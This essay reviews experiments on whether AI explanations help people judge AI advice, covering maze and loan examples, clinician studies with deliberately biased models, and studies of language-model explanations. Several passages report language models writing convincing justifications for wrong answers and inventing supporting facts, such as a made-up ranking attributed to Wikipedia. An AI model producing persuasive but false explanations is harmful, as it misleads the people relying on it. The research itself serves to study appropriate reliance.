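Their main example is a maze. Someone checking the AI's answer has to solve the maze themselves unless the AI shows a path, in which case they only have to follow it and look for walls. Many mathematical problems also have solutions that are easier to check than to find. For example, it can take a very long time to colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

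Even in a maze, checking a path can't prove that the exit is unreachable. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit can be reached, but if it crosses a wall, another path to the same exit might still exist.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Suppose the AI is asked which of three exits is closest, and it names exit A and draws a 24-step route there. The drawing shows that the route is possible, but not that exits B and C are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the AI drew the shortest routes to all three exits. They could then compare the lengths, though they would still have to trust that the AI had not missed a shorter route.

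The thesis also explains why one type of explanation can work in one task and fail in another. When an AI gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from the highlighted words alone. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the classification.

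On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the model hardly matters for a single decision. A path through a maze is just as easy to check if a separate program drew it after the AI had chosen an exit by some other method. A perfectly faithful list of a model's weights, however, may give a user no way to tell whether its answer is right. Faithfulness still matters to a developer looking for faults, or to a lender who must tell an applicant the real reasons for a refusal.

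Fok and Weld support the thesis with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five achieved synergy. Of the other 24, 21 did not achieve synergy, and three did but would have done so without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known. The table would be stronger evidence if people who had not seen the results had classified the explanations.

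Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let users verify the AI's answer. If so, explanations would help little in much of decision support. No explanation lets a lender verify today that a borrower will repay in three years. An explanation may still reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung scan labelled cancerous because of a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare. Explanations can also mislead users into accepting a wrong answer because the reason given is plausible, or rejecting a right one because the reason is bad.

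Overreliance is also hard to define when outcomes are unpredictable. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI recommends approving both, and one borrower defaults. By the usual definition, the officer who approved both relied on the AI appropriately in one case and overrelied on it in the other, though no one could have told the two applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

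Their definition is fairer to the officer but harder to apply, because someone has to estimate those expectations. The usual definition still works for comparing groups who see the same cases, since bad luck affects both groups equally. But under that definition, no one should expect overreliance on loan decisions to fall to zero as it did with the blue paths.

### Cases that fit the thesis badly

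Explanations may sometimes help even when people cannot use them to check the AI's answer. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, highlighting words in book reviews to explain the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, although the highlighted words do not show whether an answer is right. The researchers suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less. How well people can do a task themselves may therefore matter as much as what the explanation contains.

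LSAT questions are a harder case. Fok and Weld classed the short arguments that Bansal and colleagues used for these questions as impossible to verify. Cohen and colleagues later gave 80 people LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for those who also saw Bansal's arguments. Those who saw explanations written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI alone. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

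The language model's explanations may have let people verify the answers while the earlier ones did not, since a reader can follow a logical argument step by step. But two explanations of the same kind, for the same kind of question, had different effects here, and the thesis is useful to a designer only if they can tell in advance which explanations people will be able to verify.

Explanations can also help people who have not seen the AI's answer, by showing them the limits of their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports an experiment in which 149 German estate agents decided, for each of several apartments, whether to estimate the asking price themselves or delegate the task to an AI. Some of them first saw charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's predictions in general. None of the agents saw the AI's prediction for an apartment before deciding, so they could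 not verify it.

The agents greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Without charts, they expected 54% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the asking price, but only 11% did. Agents who saw charts expected 44% and achieved 14%. They were not significantly better at estimating prices, but they were less overconfident and left more apartments to the AI (54% against 41%). The average error, counting both the agents' estimates and the AI's, was about €335,000 without charts and €184,000 with them.

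When nearly everyone is overconfident and the AI is much better, anything that lowers confidence will improve the results. A second experiment, with 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, is better evidence that the charts made people more discerning. They predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans, a task in which people expected the AI to be only slightly better than themselves. The charts lowered their confidence by 6.5 percentage points on loans that people usually judge badly and by 3.6 on loans they usually judge well. The share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66%.

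The effect on confidence appeared mainly when the charts showed that the AI reasoned differently from the participant. A loan officer might see that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new customer, realise they had never considered this, and hand over new customers' applications to the AI. This would be a mistake if the AI had learned a false pattern. The experiments had no group with dummy charts, so some of the effect may have come from seeing that the task was complicated.

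These findings are compatible with Fok and Weld's thesis, which covers only people who see the AI's recommendation and make the decision themselves. The estate agents also did no better than the AI alone, which had an average error of only about €114,000. But the findings show that explanations can improve results in ways other than helping users verify the AI's answers. A designer who cannot make answers easy to check might still help users recognise which cases they should not decide alone.

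### Making people think first

If people accept an AI's advice because they don't think it through, a designer could make them stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One required people to decide before seeing the AI's advice and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

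The 199 participants were online workers who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Every version with AI included explanations, and the ordinary versions showed them immediately.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
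| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so people must have lost almost as much accuracy on meals where the AI was right as they gained on meals where it was wrong. The designs would therefore suit tasks where accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

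People also found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations. On average, they trusted the system slightly less with these designs and wanted to use it slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across all the versions, people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Preference was also a poor guide to performance in the 2020 experiment on the fat content of meals.

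Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a short questionnaire about how much people enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped people find the right ingredient whether they enjoy such work (from 8% to 29%) or not (from 9% to 26%). For the complete answer, which included the best replacement, only people who enjoy such work improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%. The designs could therefore widen the gap between users, at least on the harder part of a task.

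A 30-second wait may also lose its effect once people get used to it and spend the time checking their phones. Few studies could detect this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

Miller has a different objection, that slow, deliberate thinking is not always better. Experienced people often reach good answers by intuition, and a system that makes them reason through every case may waste that expertise. Asking them to decide first at least lets them use their intuition before the AI's answer can influence it.

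The apartment experiments offer some support for having people decide before they see a model's advice. In one of them, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its large mistakes better than people had in the two earlier experiments. The note that pointed out unusual apartments had a similar benefit without asking for a second estimate, and it is attractive because it interrupts users only when they need it. However, the researchers had chosen those apartments to mislead the model, so they knew where the note was needed, while a hospital or bank would have to find such cases itself.

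### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes a larger change, called evaluative AI, in which the user suggests one or more possible decisions and the system gives evidence for and against each, without making a recommendation. Miller compares two friends with good judgement. One always says what to do and then defends it, while the other asks what you are thinking of doing and points out the strengths and weaknesses of each idea.

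For the applicant who had missed a payment, an ordinary system would recommend refusing the loan and list the reasons. An evaluative system would let the officer consider refusal, approval and a smaller loan in turn. For approval, it might show six years in the same job as evidence in favour and the missed payment as evidence against. A counterfactual explanation might tell the officer what would have led the system to approve the loan, but not why approving it now could be a good decision.

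Miller argues that this matches how experts think. They quickly narrow a problem down to a few likely answers, then look for evidence that supports or undermines each one. A recommendation can fix their attention on a single answer too early. Without a recommendation, users have nothing to accept blindly and keep control over which options to examine.

The main argument against showing users evidence without the AI's answer is that predictions have helped more than any other part of decision support. In the visual puzzles, the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points and the explanation added nothing. A user who is worse than the AI at weighing evidence may lose more from not seeing its answer than they gain from thinking harder. The evidence could also mislead as other explanations do, for example if the system left out an important fact or the user noticed only the points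 that supported their first idea.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment tested part of the idea by highlighting words that supported each of the two possible answers to every question. People were no more accurate than when they saw reasons for only one answer, and fewer of them found the explanations useful. But they still saw the AI's recommendation, which Miller wants to remove, so the result is only weak evidence about the full proposal.

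Miller intends evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently, when they are responsible for the result and have time to explore the options. A doctor choosing between treatments for a long-term illness might have that time, while someone checking hundreds of card payments a day would not.

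## Do explanations help doctors and other professionals?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people on tasks they had never done for a living, such as judging the fat content of a meal. Professionals such as radiologists and loan officers know their own tasks much better, so they might notice when an explanation makes no sense.

Studies of professionals have produced mixed results. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of whether explanations change how well clinicians perform with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

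### Separating the prediction from the explanation

An early positive result came from operating theatres. In 2018, researchers presented a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall too low and shows which factors are raising the risk. They had trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Anaesthetists predicted these episodes better with the system than without it, but it gave them predictions and explanations together, so the predictions alone may have produced the whole improvement.

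Much of the evidence that AI helps clinicians has the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) counts 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, and 76 of them favoured using it. The review reports both good and bad effects of explainability.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's predictions, and then with both the predictions and SmoothGrad saliency maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% when the maps were added. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and because the maps always came last, practice could account for some of it.

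A study also needs to include wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice was correct, so clinicians could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

### Doctors and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a built-in bias. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

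Participants judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, coloured saliency maps laid over the X-ray. For three of the six cases, the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

| Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
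|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the model was biased, clinicians were about 2.3 points more accurate with heatmaps than without them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left them about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

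The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density changes with age. Despite this warning, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

The map was a faithful explanation, because it correctly showed that the model was using the wrong part of the image. But to benefit from it, a clinician had to know what the colours meant and then conclude that a model relying on bones was probably not detecting pneumonia. The asthma rule was easier to question because it stated the suspicious pattern in words.

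How readily doctors accept advice depends partly on the kind of explanation that comes with it. One experiment gave 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, advice on eight chest X-rays. The advice appeared to come from an AI and was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the important areas of the X-ray, while others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

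When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. When it was wrong, both groups were correct only about a quarter of the time. Physicians also followed the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The type of explanation therefore mattered, but all the physicians saw an explanation with the advice, so the experiment did not test whether either type was better than none.

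### Overseeing biased advice in hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether human oversight prevents discrimination when AI supports hiring and lending. In an experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The researchers also held interviews and workshops.

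The EU Policy Lab (2025), the group within the Centre that ran the study, reported that the professionals were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still influenced what they decided. The Lab had earlier reported that they largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). Both findings can be true because people can give little weight to both kinds of advice without noticing that one is biased.

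Gaudeul and colleagues varied the fairness of the advice, so their experiment is evidence about oversight in general rather than about explanations. But it does suggest that explanations might fail to prevent discrimination, partly because the overseer may share the bias. A manager who prefers candidates without career breaks will probably see nothing wrong with an explanation that a woman scored lower because she had one.

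Discrimination is also often invisible in a single case. Suppose 50 men and 50 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the AI recommends 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The explanation for each rejected woman might truthfully mention some weakness. The employer would discover the difference by counting recommendations, which requires no explanations.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

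Heatmaps show where a model found something important but leave the user to guess what it found. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) designed a system to show both. They had 14 dermatologists label 3,611 images of moles and melanomas (dangerous skin cancers) with the features that specialists look for, such as black dots near the edge. The system predicts which features are present and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It then names the features and outlines them on the image.

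This system uses the features in reaching its diagnosis, so it is closer to Rudin's inherently interpretable models than to a black box with a heatmap added. Users still cannot follow how the network detects each feature.

The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians in three phases. The clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the clinicians classified correctly.

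| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnoses improved accuracy significantly, but the explanations did not. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a rise of up to 11 points. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people also became more confident without clearly becoming more accurate.

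A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result with an improved version of the system. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain equivalent to slightly less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

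The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The AI was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the system showed only the explanation it was most confident in instead of all of them. The last reason is consistent with the apartment experiments, in which people who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw two.

The order of the test may be another reason. Every dermatologist first saw the images with the AI's diagnosis, then saw the same images again with explanations. A second look at each mole might have helped even without explanations, although the researchers cite evidence that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Letting half of the dermatologists start with the explanations would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look.

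Dummy explanations could show whether the dermatologists' confidence depended on the content of the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a check for a system that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the explanations so that features had the wrong contributions, then showed them to doctors without telling them about the change.

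### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, report some of the strongest results in favour of explanations. They published their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned professionals to see an AI's score with or without a heatmap, so any difference between the groups should be due to the heatmaps.

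In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Workers who saw heatmaps as well as the AI's score achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for those who saw only the score. The workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the others, and took no longer.

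The heatmaps helped workers accept more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6%, compared with 93.5% without heatmaps) and overrule more of its wrong ones (96.9%, compared with 86.4%). Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. However, the AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, so the figures for wrong predictions depend on very few images.

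In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, small abnormal areas that can be cancerous. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without them. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Based on these figures, radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions when they had heatmaps and 68% when they didn't.

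Here the heatmaps did not help radiologists catch the AI's errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. They did better overall because they followed 82.1% of correct predictions instead of 72.4%, and the AI was usually correct. It was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays, so the change in how often they followed it produced

45 × (0.821 − 0.724) ≈ 4.4 more right answers

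and

5 × (0.577 − 0.508) ≈ 0.3 fewer right answers,

or about four more in total.

If the radiologists had used a worse model in the same way, the heatmaps would have helped less, and would have lowered accuracy once the AI was right less than about 42% of the time. Radiologists would probably change their behaviour if they noticed so many errors, but a good average result still does not mean that explanations protect people from a faulty model.

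### Why the results differ

The two chest X-ray studies partly agree. With a standard model, Jabbour and colleagues also found slightly better performance with heatmaps, by 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest that their effect was larger because their participants did not also see a biased model, which can make people distrust all the predictions.

The AI's errors also differed. Senoner and colleagues' models made occasional mistakes, while Jabbour and colleagues' biased models consistently used the wrong information. A false alarm may be easy to dismiss because nothing looks wrong at the highlighted spot. But a model that overestimates pneumonia in old people can give a plausible answer for each of them, since many old people do get pneumonia.

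How easily users can check the highlighted evidence probably matters most. On a circuit board, the heatmap marked places that differed from a faultless product, and a worker could check those places for missing components. Because a missing component is a defect, this check could settle whether the board was defective. This fits Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

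Medical evidence is rarely decisive. A dermatologist can check whether a mole has black dots near its edge, but the dots only make melanoma more likely. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) similarly found that when radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread, highlighted areas helped them check individual lesions, but not the reasoning that led from the lesions to the cancer's stage. The radiologists most trusted a different explanation, which resembled clinical reasoning but took more mental effort to use.

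A heatmap might help more under time pressure if it saves people from searching the whole image. The factory workers had little time and benefited greatly. The fraud analysts studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues worked more slowly with explanations and were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because they had to read the explanations as well as the purchase details. But none of these experiments varied the time available, so the effect of time pressure remains a guess.

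People with more expertise do not consistently gain much more from explanations. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory staff, perhaps because almost anyone can see a missing component. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles through a magnifying instrument gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 study found no relationship between this benefit and years of experience.

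### Are explanations a false hope in medicine?

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health that current explanation methods offer false hope to doctors who want to know whether to trust a particular prediction. One problem is that doctors have to guess which feature in a highlighted area the AI used, and may assume it was the one they find suspicious.

They recommended thorough validation instead, which means testing a system on new patients, both from the hospitals that supplied its training data and from elsewhere. London similarly argues that doctors should judge AI, like drugs, by evidence that it works.

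The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports their position. Heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the model's biased predictions, but a hospital could have found the bias by testing the model separately on patients aged 80 or over. The fault would be clear without a heatmap if the model predicted pneumonia for nearly all of these patients when only a third had it.

Validation can miss faults too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. Such a model could work well on test patients from hospitals where priests visit the dying, then fail if a hospital changed its visiting arrangements. The article argues that clinicians should check models for such patterns for as long as they use them, much as they watch for drug side effects.

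This is a good argument for explaining models to the clinicians who evaluate them. A committee that learns about the priest's visits can have the model corrected before any doctor uses it, as the pneumonia team could with the asthma rule. The argument is a weaker reply to Ghassemi and colleagues, who mainly object to relying on explanations for decisions about individual patients.

Chanda and colleagues reply more directly, agreeing that validation is important but arguing that doctors also need good reason to trust a system. They say explanations can provide this if they name features doctors recognise. Their system avoids some of the guesswork of heatmaps, but in 2024 it increased trust much more than accuracy, and the small improvement in 2025 needs to be confirmed by a study that varies the order.

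Explanations often increase clinicians' trust in AI, but not always. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) found that explanations were associated with more trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. The 2026 review of clinicians' performance also mentions studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, so they can sometimes recognise a bad reason.

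It is therefore fair to call heatmaps a "false hope" for protecting against a biased model, but the phrase is too sweeping for explanations in general. The factory results show that an explanation can improve individual decisions when it points to something the user can check. A hospital would need evidence that explanations work this way in its own task before relying on them for safety.

### What happens to patients

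None of these experiments with clinicians measured whether patients recovered, because the participants judged written cases or stored images. More realistic tests with simulated patients have the same limit. For example, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin with simulated sepsis, and an experimenter playing a nurse asked them what to prescribe.

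Wang and Baiocchi point out that trials of AI assistance often give the system to one person, such as a doctor, and need to measure its effect on another, such as a patient. The patient's benefit depends on what the doctor does with the system's alert, so when a trial finds no benefit, the prediction may have been sound but presented to doctors in an unhelpful form. Of the 274 randomised trials in their review, 149 were medical, but most compared having AI with not having it, so they do not isolate the effect of explanations.

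A trial that isolated the effect of explanations on deaths could need more than a million patients. Suppose 10% of patients die, explanations lead to a correct diagnosis for an extra 1.5 patients in every 100, and the correct diagnosis saves the lives of one in ten of those extra patients. Deaths would fall from 10% to 9.85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 620,000 patients in each group. A hospital could more easily measure something closer to the decision, such as how quickly patients receive the right treatment or how many receive drugs they do not need.

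Evidence from live use is also scarce in anaesthetics, where one of the early successes took place. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that prediction models often outperform conventional risk scores but that few hospitals use them at the bedside. It lists the lack of evidence from prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study, among the field's critical gaps.

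Outside medicine, Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud experiment came closer than most to measuring practical consequences because it estimated the retailer's losses. However, the analysts were reviewing past purchases.

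## Do explanations written by language models help?

Unlike a heatmap, a large language model can state reasons in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. But its way of producing explanations is very different from the methods used in most earlier experiments.

LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers by running the model being explained. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. This procedure doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation that produced the answer, and the model can write one for any answer, right or wrong. For example, it can write a fluent paragraph on why a lender should refuse the applicant with the missed payment, citing that payment and the debts, and an equally fluent one on why the lender should approve the same applicant, citing six years in the same job.

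An explanation of this kind usually argues that the answer is correct, which is not evidence of how the model reached it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared Theta's explanations with ChatGPT in 2024. When Theta's answer was wrong, they got the explanation by asking ChatGPT why that answer was correct. Some responses also included links to three real, relevant sources found with an AI search engine.

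| Theta's response | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped both when it was right and when it was wrong. People did badly overall because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help.

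People also could not tell good explanations from bad ones. When there were no sources, they rated Theta's justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong (28% with an explanation, 65% without).

Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers, but they are not necessarily the best choice for every system. Adding an explanation to the sources gained 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. If people used a more accurate assistant in the same way, showing both would give better results overall once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models are far more accurate than that on questions like these.

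Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely both to click and to get the answer right, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One of Theta's included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, people were right 30% of the time and accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time. When it did not, they were right 17% of the time. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction,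 and those questions may have differed in other ways.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied whether people can judge from an explanation how likely an answer is to be right. Across several experiments, 301 people read answers from three language models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

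The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Users do not normally see these numbers. The models gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only about 59% or 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

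In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the answer and the phrase.

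The phrases about certainty were more useful. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". The researchers then reanalysed only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, without running a new experiment. In those responses, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely.

However, knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help people find a better one. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A doctor who reads "I am not sure" can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, so the same warning could be more useful in a hospital.

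### Arguments on both sides

If a language model can argue for any answer, a designer could have it argue both sides and let the user decide. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They recruited 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Each worker judged whether 20 claims were true, with one of five kinds of help, so each group had only 16 people.

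ChatGPT wrote the explanations after receiving ten passages from Wikipedia, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Some workers saw one explanation with a verdict, while others saw arguments for and against the claim side by side.

| What people saw | People right when ChatGPT's verdict was right | People right when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
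| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People given a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict were less accurate than people given no help. Showing arguments on both sides removed this harm, but also much of the benefit when the verdict was right. It probably lowered accuracy overall, because the verdict was usually right. Accuracy rose 21 percentage points on the 22% of claims where the verdict was wrong and fell 14 points on the other 78%, a net loss of about 6 points.

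This is a closer test of Miller's evaluative AI than the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, because people saw evidence for each side and no recommendation. The result is discouraging for people who know little about the subject. They mostly chose whichever argument seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could make the argument for a false claim seem strong by inventing a fact. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT ranked him third and attributed that ranking to Wikipedia. Readers couldn't tell which ranking was right without looking it up.

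The arguments helped most when ChatGPT could not make a case for the wrong side. It then sometimes gave the same verdict twice, which showed people which answer to give. A newer model that argues more skilfully for wrong answers might give this clue less often.

The explanations saved time. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the Wikipedia passages, and were about equally accurate overall (74% and 73%). With both, they took 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than with the passages alone.

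### Doctors with chatbots

Doctors know more about the questions they are asked than these online workers did, but most trials with doctors test a whole chatbot, so they cannot isolate the effect of its explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in one randomised trial scored higher on patient-care tasks with GPT-4 but took longer, and physicians in a 2026 trial made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources. Neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

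*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when doctors read the sources behind an AI's answer. The study used an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

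The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were both about 64%, so they did not simply copy CORA. But the results differed greatly between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
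|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was generally sensible for the physicians to follow CORA's answer when its sources seemed to support it. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources thought they supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. In the first column of the table, the physicians corrected 93 mistakes and gave up 15 right answers. The danger is that these doctors lost most of their usual resistance to bad advice when it came with a misleading citation.

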